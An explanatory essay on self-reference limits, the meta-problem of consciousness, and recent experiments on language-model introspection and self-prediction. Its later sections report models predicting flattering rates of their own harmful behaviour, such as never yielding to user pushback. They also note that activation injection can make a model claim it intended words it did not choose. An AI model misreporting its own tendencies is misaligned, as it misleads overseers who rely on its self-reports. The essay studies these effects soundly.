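However, PA can't drop the condition "if PA is consistent". An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so proving that some sentence is unprovable in PA would amount to proving that PA is consistent. PA therefore can't prove that there is anything it can't prove. This part of Buono's claim is correct, but it restates Gödel's theorem. People who state PA's limits without the condition are assuming that PA is consistent. A machine can also add that assumption as an axiom, but it then has a stronger system whose consistency it can't prove.

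Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove some other limits unconditionally. For example, it proves that no program, including the one that lists PA's own theorems, can decide which programs halt.

Buono gives two reasons for the broader claim. The first is that a system that represents itself would contain an infinite hierarchy of levels. This is the map regress, and quines show that a self-description doesn't need those levels. The second reason is that each rule changes one expression at a time, so no series of steps can lead to a conclusion about all the rules.

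Buono's example is a system with two rules for addition and an expression, *a* + *b*, that neither rule can change. A system with only those two rules can't state this fact. But Peano arithmetic (PA) can represent the rules as numbers, compare each with *a* + *b*, and prove that neither applies. PA can prove facts about its own axioms and rules in the same way.

Buono accepts that people have the same limit if they are finite systems. The paper also suggests that if consciousness requires recognising one's own structural limits, no finite system is fully conscious. By Buono's reasoning, that would include people, if they are finite.

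## Whether an incomplete self-model explains why consciousness seems mysterious

A more common proposal than Buono's is that consciousness seems mysterious to those who have it because their self-knowledge is limited. A brain needs to track its own states, but not every cell and signal that produces them. When people look inward, they therefore find a pain or a patch of red with no visible parts or mechanism, and they sincerely report that it is simple, private and impossible to explain physically. On this view, a machine with the same kind of self-model would say the same.

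### The meta-problem

Scientists know in principle how to explain what a brain does, such as telling colours apart or controlling speech, because they only have to find a mechanism that does it. But they could apparently explain all of this and still not know why any experience comes with it, or why seeing red feels like anything. Chalmers (2018) calls this the hard problem in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*. The meta-problem is to explain why people think there is a hard problem.

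Saying "I can't see how pain could be a brain process" is behaviour, so the meta-problem should be one of the easier problems. But a solution must not mention consciousness. If we said that people find consciousness puzzling because it *is* puzzling, we would have to explain consciousness first.

Self-models are an obvious place to look for an explanation of why consciousness seems mysterious, but Chalmers thinks that citing them is only a start. We also need to know why a gap in a self-model would produce this particular kind of puzzlement.

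### Self-models kept simple for use

Minsky attributes the puzzlement to a self-model with two parts. People can answer "How tall am I?" by consulting their model of themselves. To answer "What kind of thing am I?", they have to describe that model, so they need a model of the model. Their self-model has one part for weights, shapes and forces and another for goals, meanings and social life, so they report that they have a body and a mind. They get confused when they try to say how the two are related, because the parts of the model overlap in ways that are hard to describe.

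Minsky expected this division to outlast a complete science of the brain. Chemists kept their own concepts after quantum theory because its basic ideas were too remote from most practical problems. Brain science is similarly remote from everyday explanations of what people do. He thought people believe in free will because they dislike the idea that either rules or chance control them, and so add a third part to their self-model, the will. This part stays empty because whenever they notice a regularity in their behaviour, they move it to the part governed by rules.

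He predicted that intelligent machines would be as confused and stubborn about these questions as people are. But he also thought a machine could contain a complete description of itself, so the two parts are an economical way to organise a self-model rather than a logical necessity.

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger emphasises a different omission. He calls a representation transparent if the person can't attend to the earlier processing that produced it, and so doesn't experience it as a representation. For example, someone looking at an apple seems to be in direct contact with it. *The Problem With Metzinger* quotes his view that there have never been any selves, only "conscious self-models that could not be recognized as models". This transparency results from how brains happen to be organised, not from a theorem. Chalmers points out that Metzinger uses facts about experience to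 explain mistaken beliefs about the self, whereas the meta-problem is about beliefs about experience.

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano addresses those beliefs in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious* (2019). Attention, in the scientific sense, is a process in which the brain strengthens some signals and weakens their competitors. Graziano proposes that the brain controls attention with a simplified model of it, the attention schema, much as it controls an arm with a rough model of the arm. On his account, the schema leaves out neurons, synapses and networks because the brain doesn't need those details to control attention. It describes attention as something inside us that can take hold of an apple, or of the thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and make it vivid. A brain that relied on this description would claim to have a non-physical experience of the apple.

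Graziano's main evidence is that people's reports of awareness usually match what they are attending to. Experiments have found attention without awareness, but Graziano thinks none has convincingly shown awareness without attention. Chalmers suspects that the brain models perception, or representation in general, rather than attention, since people are surprised to learn that either can be unconscious. Graziano replies that reports of awareness track attention specifically, not everything the brain represents.

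### Versions that appeal to theorems

Szangolies (2021), in *Self-Reference, Self-Representation, and the Logic of Intentionality*, argues that the hard problem can't be solved. Szangolies imagines patterns of brain activity that reproduce themselves as von Neumann's automaton does. Each pattern reads its own description, proves what its actions would lead to, and builds a successor, which is the next state of mind. Before building it, the pattern should establish that the successor will reason correctly, but by Löb's theorem it can't prove this in general about a successor that reasons with the same system.

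Szangolies thinks intrinsic properties let the pattern overcome this obstacle, and borrows an analogy from the philosopher William Seager to explain them. The axioms of arithmetic don't settle whether their Gödel sentence is true, because it is true in some structures that satisfy the axioms and false in others. Likewise, physical theories describe how things are related but not what those things are like in themselves. Szangolies identifies these intrinsic properties with the felt qualities of experience, and concludes that no theory could capture them.

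Löb's theorem is not about experience, so the conclusion depends on the analogy. The analogy is weak because we can write down a Gödel sentence and prove it in a stronger system, but nobody has suggested what it would mean to prove the look of red. Szangolies also wants intrinsic properties to influence what the pattern does. But a system that acts on proofs acts the same way whichever structure we take its axioms to describe, because the proofs are the same. If the tape specifies one structure, that can change what the system does, but then the structure is part of an ordinary description.

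*Modelling Qualia with Physical Computers* (Sóstai, 2024) uses limits on prediction to answer Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment, in which Mary has spent her life in black-and-white surroundings and knows every physical fact. When she first sees a red apple, she seems to learn something new, which suggests that the physical facts leave something out.

Sóstai replies that a purely physical computer could be in the same position. Suppose a camera's pictures pass through a filter before reaching an agent, which tries to predict whether the next one will be yellow. The agent can't see the filter's program, and many programs would fit the pictures so far. If the filter may run any program, the halting theorem rules out a prediction method that always works. For systems with a time limit, Sóstai uses Lloyd's argument that a general predictor sometimes takes longer than the process it predicts.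 Even a "Mary-demon" that knew all the physical facts could not predict some of its own sensory states, because it is part of the physical world. According to Sóstai, the surprise when such a state arrives is a quale, a felt quality of experience.

The theorems are sound, but one of the examples isn't. Sóstai describes a filter that picks a program at random and colours the picture green if the program stops and red if it never does. No such filter can exist, because it would have to solve the halting problem. A filter with a time limit could exist, but then anyone with enough extra time could predict the colour.

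A more serious problem is that failing to predict a sensory state is different from not knowing what it is like. If someone tells Mary the day before that the apple will be red, she can predict its colour correctly, but according to Jackson she will still learn something when she sees it. A coin toss is hard to predict, but nobody thinks its result is beyond physical explanation.

### Why a gap is not enough

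Tally's self-model is incomplete too, but Tally never reports a mystery. People also don't usually find something mysterious just because they don't understand it. Few of us could say how the pancreas helps digest a meal, but we don't conclude that digestion is non-physical. Chalmers makes the same point about computers, whose inner workings most users know nothing about.

In 1968 David Armstrong compared consciousness to a stage illusion in which a cloth hides a woman's head and the audience sees a headless woman. He thought that people fail to notice that experience is a brain process, and so it seems to them that it isn't one. Chalmers objects that when something hides a person's head, we don't usually see a headless person. An incomplete self-model might explain why experience doesn't seem physical, but we also need to know why it seems *non*-physical.

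Graziano answers a version of this objection from the philosopher François Kammerer. When someone taps you on the shoulder, the brain's model of the touch includes its location and pressure but not taste. You don't wonder what the touch tastes like, because taste is irrelevant to touch. Similarly, the attention schema doesn't include weight or hardness, so these seem irrelevant to the experience it describes.

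This answer deals well with some of the counterexamples. The brain's model of the arm leaves out the muscle fibres, but it includes size and weight, so arms seem physical. Most of us have no built-in model of digestion and know about it only from other people. A stomach ache, which we do notice from the inside, seems as hard to explain as any other pain.

Beliefs are a harder case. My belief that Canberra is in Australia doesn't seem to have a weight or hardness, and I know I have it without evidence. But Chalmers points out that beliefs puzzle people much less than pains and colours do. Graziano could reply that the attention schema covers only beliefs we are currently thinking about. Even so, thinking about Canberra seems less mysterious than having a toothache.

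One explanation of the difference, which Chalmers finds promising, is based on an analogy with colour vision. Surfaces reflect light in complicated ways, but the visual system can keep track of them by placing each on a few scales, such as red to green and blue to yellow. Colours then look like simple qualities of objects. If introspection uses simple qualities to keep track of sensations, but not of beliefs, only sensations will seem impossible to break down into physical parts. This doesn't explain why people readily accept that objects lack the simple colours they seem to have, but strongly resist the idea that nobody really feels pain.

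*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) instead attributes the apparent mystery to an unreasonable standard of explanation. We usually accept an explanation if it lets us grasp how something works. But people hope to be perfectly understood, by others or by themselves, so they expect an explanation of experience to convey all its richness, which no description can do. On this account, digestion doesn't seem mysterious in the same way because nobody expects an explanation of it to reproduce the process.

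### Whether explaining the judgement is enough

Suppose someone explains, without mentioning consciousness, why we judge that pain is more than a brain process. Illusionists, who hold that consciousness as we conceive of it is an illusion, think nothing else would need explaining. They can argue that if our beliefs about consciousness would be the same whether or not it existed, we have no good reason to hold them. In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, Frankish (2019) asks what could justify realists' confidence that consciousness is real once all their intuitions have been explained away.

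Chalmers, a realist, replies that a scientist could explain my belief that there is a table in front of me entirely in terms of my brain, but the belief is still justified if a table caused that brain activity. An explanation that leaves consciousness out therefore undermines our beliefs about consciousness only if consciousness plays no part in producing them. Chalmers also argues that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, so our knowledge of them needn't depend on a causal connection. But he admits some discomfort remains, because if the same brain processes could occur without consciousness, it seems lucky that our reports are true.

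Physicalist realists can avoid this coincidence by holding that experiences are brain processes, so the experience itself helps cause the report. *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* argues that orthodox physicalism also explains the intuitions naturally.

Some illusionists make the weaker claim that experience exists but only seems simple and non-physical. Chalmers argues that this doesn't remove the hard problem, which arises as long as there is something it is like to be us. Graziano mostly stays out of the dispute, and says that the attention schema explains how a machine makes claims about experience, not how a brain produces experience. Realists could accept that explanation as an account of how real experience appears to us, and illusionists could accept it as an account of the illusion.

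### What would count as evidence

If puzzlement about consciousness comes from a self-model that all human brains share, it should be common across cultures. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, argue from a cross-cultural study and earlier research that the concept of consciousness behind the hard problem is not widespread. In a 2010 study they build on, ordinary people were much more willing to say that a robot could see red than that it could feel pain, which suggests that people don't group the two as experiences. Chalmers replies that "see" can also mean just detecting something, and that people could be puzzled by pain and colour separately without a general concept of experience. He also cites a 2018 study in which people judged phenomena tied to subjective experience to be relatively hard for science to explain.

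Asking people for their considered opinion is a less direct test. In a survey of professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 56% accepted physicalism about the mind and 27% rejected it, but a physicalist may still find the opposite view intuitive. Graziano's theory predicts this kind of conflict. He imagines changing a girl's brain so that her sight, her memories and her sense of her own body all represent her as a puppy. If someone pointed out that puppies can't understand English, she might accept the argument and still feel certain that she was a puppy.

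Researchers can also build the proposed mechanisms. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris wrote a simple program whose reports resemble human reports about consciousness in some ways. Chalmers notes that most people would deny that such a simple program is conscious, so such reports are weak evidence that a machine has experiences. They are also weak evidence about self-models if the machine learned them from people. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found such reports in language models, but these models learn from human writing, which contains many claims about experience.

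A better test would use agents that had never encountered such claims and change only their self-models. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) uses a suitable method to study confidence. It tests the same trained agent with its self-model working and with the self-model's output replaced by zeros, to see whether the agent gets worse at judging its own answers but not at the task. Researchers could do the same with an agent that can describe its own states, and see whether it stops describing them as non-physical.

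Researchers could also replace an agent's simplified self-model with a detailed one. If Graziano is right, an agent that relied on a full physical model of its own attention should no longer claim that its awareness is non-physical. Sóstai's argument implies that the detail would make little difference if the agent still couldn't predict what it was about to sense. If Szangolies is right, neither more detail nor better predictions would let the agent explain its experiences, because any description would leave out their intrinsic properties.

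## What the limits imply for AI introspection, and what experiments show

A self-model can explain why a system claims to have experiences even if the claims are false, but developers who ask a language model how it will behave need its answers to be true. How much accurate information its answers could give them depends on which kind of completeness they expect.

### The five kinds of completeness in a language model

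A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the model's weights to compute numbers called activations.

A complete description of a language model has to include its weights. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion of them, and at 16 bits each they take up 140 gigabytes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A window of a million tokens holds about 4 megabytes of text, so the weights would fill it 35,000 times.

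With the right tools, though, a model could open the file containing its own weights and search or run it, just as an engineer can look up any part of an airliner. Zhang and colleagues point out that the description must also cover the machinery that runs the weights, but needn't be a literal copy of every weight. So a complete description is possible, although most chatbots have no access to their own files.

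If nobody interferes with a model's activations, the weights and the text so far determine them, apart from small rounding differences between computers. The weight file and the transcript are therefore a complete record of the model's state. The two-bit observer who copied the third bit had a complete record for a similar reason, and both records have the same weakness. If someone changes the activations directly, the transcript no longer determines them.

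A model can predict its answer to a prompt by running a copy of itself on that prompt, which takes as much computation as a full run. If it chooses tokens partly at random, it needs many runs to estimate how likely each answer is. It can't do this for every possible prompt, because there are far too many. Rerunning also can't produce a correct yes or no to "Is your answer to this question no?", and such questions also rule out complete self-knowledge. Language models have no soundness to prove, because they sometimes state falsehoods.

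### Whether an AI can certify its own generality

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that an AI can't establish that it has artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Majumdar defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance and a budget of time, memory and other resources. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Whether an agent meets the definition depends only on how it behaves.
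2. Some agents meet the definition and others don't.
3. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide correctly, for every agent's text, whether that agent meets it.
4. Any procedure inside an agent is a program, so no agent contains a procedure that decides this for every agent.
5. So an AI can't certify its own generality, and plans for self-improvement that depend on such certification are "ill-posed".

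Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, because an AI certifying itself has to be right about only one agent, and an AI improving itself only about the few successors it is considering. Majumdar writes that the theorem rules out such procedures "in general", but as with Wolpert's self-simulating universes, this means only that no single procedure works for every case.

Step 3 also has a problem, because Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget and Rice's theorem doesn't cover behaviour over a limited number of steps. Suppose the definition requires success on 95% of a list of 1,000 tasks, with at most a million steps for each. A program can run any agent on the whole list in at most a billion steps and count the successes. If there are infinitely many tasks, exact certification may be impossible, but a random sample of 10,000 would usually give the success rate to within one percentage point.

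Majumdar gives the certifier the same resources as the agent, to avoid "trivializing the question". The certifier might then have too few resources for certification, but that obstacle is unrelated to Rice's theorem. Lloyd's argument about deadlines would be more relevant.

Another of Majumdar's conclusions is better supported: a claim of generality means little without a statement of which tasks it covers. An agent that succeeds on 96% of tasks passes a 95% standard, but its success rate drops to about 94% if 2% of the tasks are replaced with ones it always fails. An outside examiner who doesn't know the mix of tasks faces the same uncertainty, so this difficulty isn't specific to self-certification.

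### What counts as privileged access

Experimenters usually test whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about its own states that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict features of their own answers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that a model in that study predicted its own behaviour better than an equally informed outside model did.

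Siyuan Song and colleagues objected in 2025 that similar models predict each other well, so a model could have an advantage in predicting itself simply because it is most similar to itself, without inspecting anything. They compared models' stated judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models gave to sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did.

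Song and colleagues also examined models' reports of their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), a model that had just written a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, and one that had written a "factual" sentence generally reported a low one, whatever the real setting was. A different model that read the same text could guess the temperature equally well.

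Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in experiments that seemed to involve a model's activations more directly. In one, experimenters sorted sentences about right and wrong actions into two groups by the activations each one produced in the model. They then showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that received only the input, before any layer had processed it, and these matched or beat the model. The model could therefore have succeeded without introspection, even though the labels were based on its activations.

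An experiment on conflicting beliefs gave a similar result. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France is given evidence that the capital is Rome, then predicts the strength of its original belief on a three-level scale. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma-3-27B, a model from Google, 48%. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 57% respectively. Its input didn't show that there was a conflict, so the models' scores are no evidence that they examined their beliefs.

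### Planting a thought

One way to exclude such clues is to change the activations and leave the text alone. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models at Anthropic, the company that makes them:

1. Lindsey asked the model to talk about a word such as "bread", recorded the activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents bread.
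2. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and that some trials would include an injection.
3. On those trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the activations in one layer while asking whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about.
4. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported a thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the word.

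The order mattered because a model that had already written "bread" could have inferred the thought from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injections didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

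The model failed most trials. Weak injections often went unnoticed, and strong ones took over the reply. After an injection of "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey did not explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injection.

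In another test, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model described the word as an accident. If Lindsey also injected the bread pattern into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to determine whether a word was intended. It also means that someone who can alter those activations can make a model claim it intended words it didn't choose.

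### Whether models recognise the thought or only a disturbance

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection on 54% of coherent trials and Llama on 32%. Neither reported one in the trials without an injection. Both were much worse at naming the injected concept, reaching at most 14% at any layer.

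The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then make up a likely answer. They compare this to a well-known theory that people notice that something has happened in their minds and invent the details.

Their controls also show that an injection can easily produce false reports. At one setting, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real, because at some layers the models reported their own injected thoughts clearly more often than they made any of these false claims.

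Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an altered activation from an odd prompt. In an added condition, they left the activations alone and instead told the model, for example, that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Lindsey's basic result had replicated in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, but both models often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when the possible answers included a manipulated prompt, the models couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

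Lindsey's definition of introspection allows for this. It requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes through an internal route, not through the model's own output. The model must also register some fact about its state before reporting it, but that fact can be as simple as a thought being unusual. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent its state *as* a state. They point out that a rule could detect injections by printing "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too large, without representing anything about thoughts.

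Part of this disagreement is about the word "introspection". The results agree fairly well on what matters to someone who wants to use the models' reports. Some models can detect a disturbance that leaves no trace in the text, so they have privileged access to at least one fact about themselves. But their reports of what the disturbance was or where it came from are unreliable.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how the detection works in Gemma3-27B. Some internal features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that normally make the answer "no" more likely. The mechanism is absent from models trained only to predict text. It appears after a later stage of training, in which developers show the model pairs of replies and teach it to prefer one to the other.

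Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control their activations as well as report on them. They told a model to repeat the same neutral sentence 50 times and to raise a score, without explaining that the score measured, for example, how positive the activations were. Since the sentence never changed, the model could succeed only by changing something internal. In tests of four models, measured positivity rose over the turns even when the scores were random. Rewarding positivity had small, inconsistent effects in some settings.

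### Asking a model what it would do

Injected thoughts are momentary states, but developers more often want to know about habits. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict how often they will behave in certain ways, using nine evaluations of behaviors such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules. They tested six small or medium-sized models, plus three of the strongest available both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

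One evaluation measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when a user pushes back. Blandfort and Pawar asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and compared the model with other predictors.

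| Information supplied | Model about itself | Model about AI agents in general | Another source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | Other models about themselves: +0.10 |
| The model's measured record in other situations | +0.19 | Not tested | A separate model with the same record: +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | Other models about themselves: +0.35 |

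More information helped, but questions about the model itself did only about as well as questions about AI agents in general. The difference between their correlations, +0.24 and +0.28, is too small to be statistically reliable. The average behaviour of other models gave a correlation of +0.53 without any questions to the model. Blandfort and Pawar also found that each model's answers had a correlation of +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models.

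These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because a model would then have nothing distinctive to know about itself. The models did behave almost alike in one evaluation, which measured which academic subjects they find hard. But on some of the rule-breaking evaluations, almost all of the measurable variation was specific to each model, and the models still failed to predict it.

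The one reliable effect of naming the model was to make its answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. In the test with user pushback, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give way 0% of the time in every subject. A model's claim that it would never do something is therefore weak evidence about how it behaves.

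The strongest models were no better at this. They predicted the behavior of AI assistants more accurately, but their predictions matched smaller models' behavior about as well as their own. The comparison is too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

### Training a model on its own record

One possible remedy is to train a model on records of its own measured behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, and all four became better at predicting their behaviour. But the training also changed that behaviour, so a model could end up partly describing how it behaved before the training.

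This is the pollster's problem again, with training in place of publication. A record is correct only if a model trained on it still behaves as the record says, so a correct record is a fixed point. After one round of training, models came closer to a fixed point if their behaviour had changed less. Gemma-4-31B's behaviour barely changed, and it almost reached one. Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour changed about five times as much. Further rounds might bring such a model closer, but repeated correction doesn't always settle, as in the dimmer lamp example.

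The improvement was also narrow. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training, in which a model learns to predict features of its answer to a single prompt. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its habits hardly changed, from +0.18 to +0.19.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation they haven't tested. When a model is about to answer a prompt, its activations already contain information about the answer, so training only has to connect that information to a report. A habit is a pattern across thousands of prompts, and no single run contains it, so the model can memorise facts about its habits but can't get them from its activations.

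### Evidence that models do know something

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from asking models to explain particular decisions. In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would decide about a patient who differs in at most two respects. If the explanation is informative, the predictor should guess more accurately after reading it.

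Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, including medical, business and moral decisions. A model's explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of predictors' mistakes about its decisions. The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision. In all five families of models, a model's own explanations eliminated more mistakes than the replacements did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves.

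The advantage is real but may have another explanation. The substitute explanations came from models explaining their own decisions, and two models can reach the same decision for different reasons. If a model tends to give weight to age, that tendency could shape both its decision and its explanation, even if the model never examined how it decided. Song and colleagues' point about similarity also applies here. A stricter comparison would give an outside model a long record of the first model's decisions and ask it to explain them.

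Between about 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, although its explanation implied that it would drive on again.

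*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) also reports a self-prediction advantage, but without any special training. In one task, a model had to predict a specified word, one of the first ten words of its reply, before writing any of it. In another, it had to predict which side of a moral dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Similarity could again be part of the reason.

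These findings are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's. Mayne and colleagues gave the models a specific case, and the models' explanations only had to hold for very similar cases, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on the inner workings of AI systems, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

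### Whether the failures come near a theoretical limit

The impossibility theorems explain very little of this. A diagonal argument needs a question whose answer depends on the system's own reply. Blandfort and Pawar measured behaviour and asked for predictions separately, so a prediction of 30% did not change the true rate. The size of the model was not an obstacle either. A model doesn't need 140 gigabytes to state how often it gives way to users, because each rate is a single number, and the average of other models' rates was a better guess than the model's own prediction.

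Naming a later word in advance comes closer to a limit. A model has to run through its layers at least ten times to write the tenth word, but it has far fewer runs in which to predict that word. Lloyd's argument still allows shortcuts that usually work, and Llama 3.3 70B named the right word 60% of the time.

Ordinary causes explain the failures better than a theoretical limit does. Blandfort and Pawar point out that models learn from a lot of text about AI assistants in general, and that nothing in their usual training rewards them for keeping track of their own tendencies. Developers also train models in ways that discourage some true reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that weakening one trained habit raised Gemma3-27B's detection of injected thoughts from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A different small adjustment raised detection by 75 percentage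 points on concepts it hadn't been trained on, without adding false alarms. Such small changes wouldn't have helped this much if a theoretical limit had caused the failures.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that accurate self-reports appeared during training. They taught a model with 32 billion parameters to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with randomly generated preferences. One character, for instance, cared to a certain degree about the noise and price of washing machines. The training showed the model only which item each character chose. They then asked the model how much weight it gave to each feature. The model couldn't work out the answers from common sense, because the preferences were random.

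Partway through training, the model chose well, but the correlation between its stated weights and its actual choices was only 0.25. After three times as much training, its choices were only slightly better, but the correlation had risen to 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe its preferences. The information about its preferences had moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the model that produce reports may be better able to use it. In a smaller model that couldn't describe its preferences accurately, confining the training to the earlier layers made the reports much more accurate.

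*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) likewise found that models can learn to report low-level internal signals, using some of the same components that detect injected thoughts. Both results show that a model's failure to report something today may be due more to its training than to a limit on what is possible, though neither shows that a model could learn to report everything about itself.

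For many purposes, developers need only accurate self-descriptions, which don't have to come from introspection. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a system could describe its behaviour accurately if it could look up its own test results. The results would have to come from the current version of the system, since further training could make them out of date.
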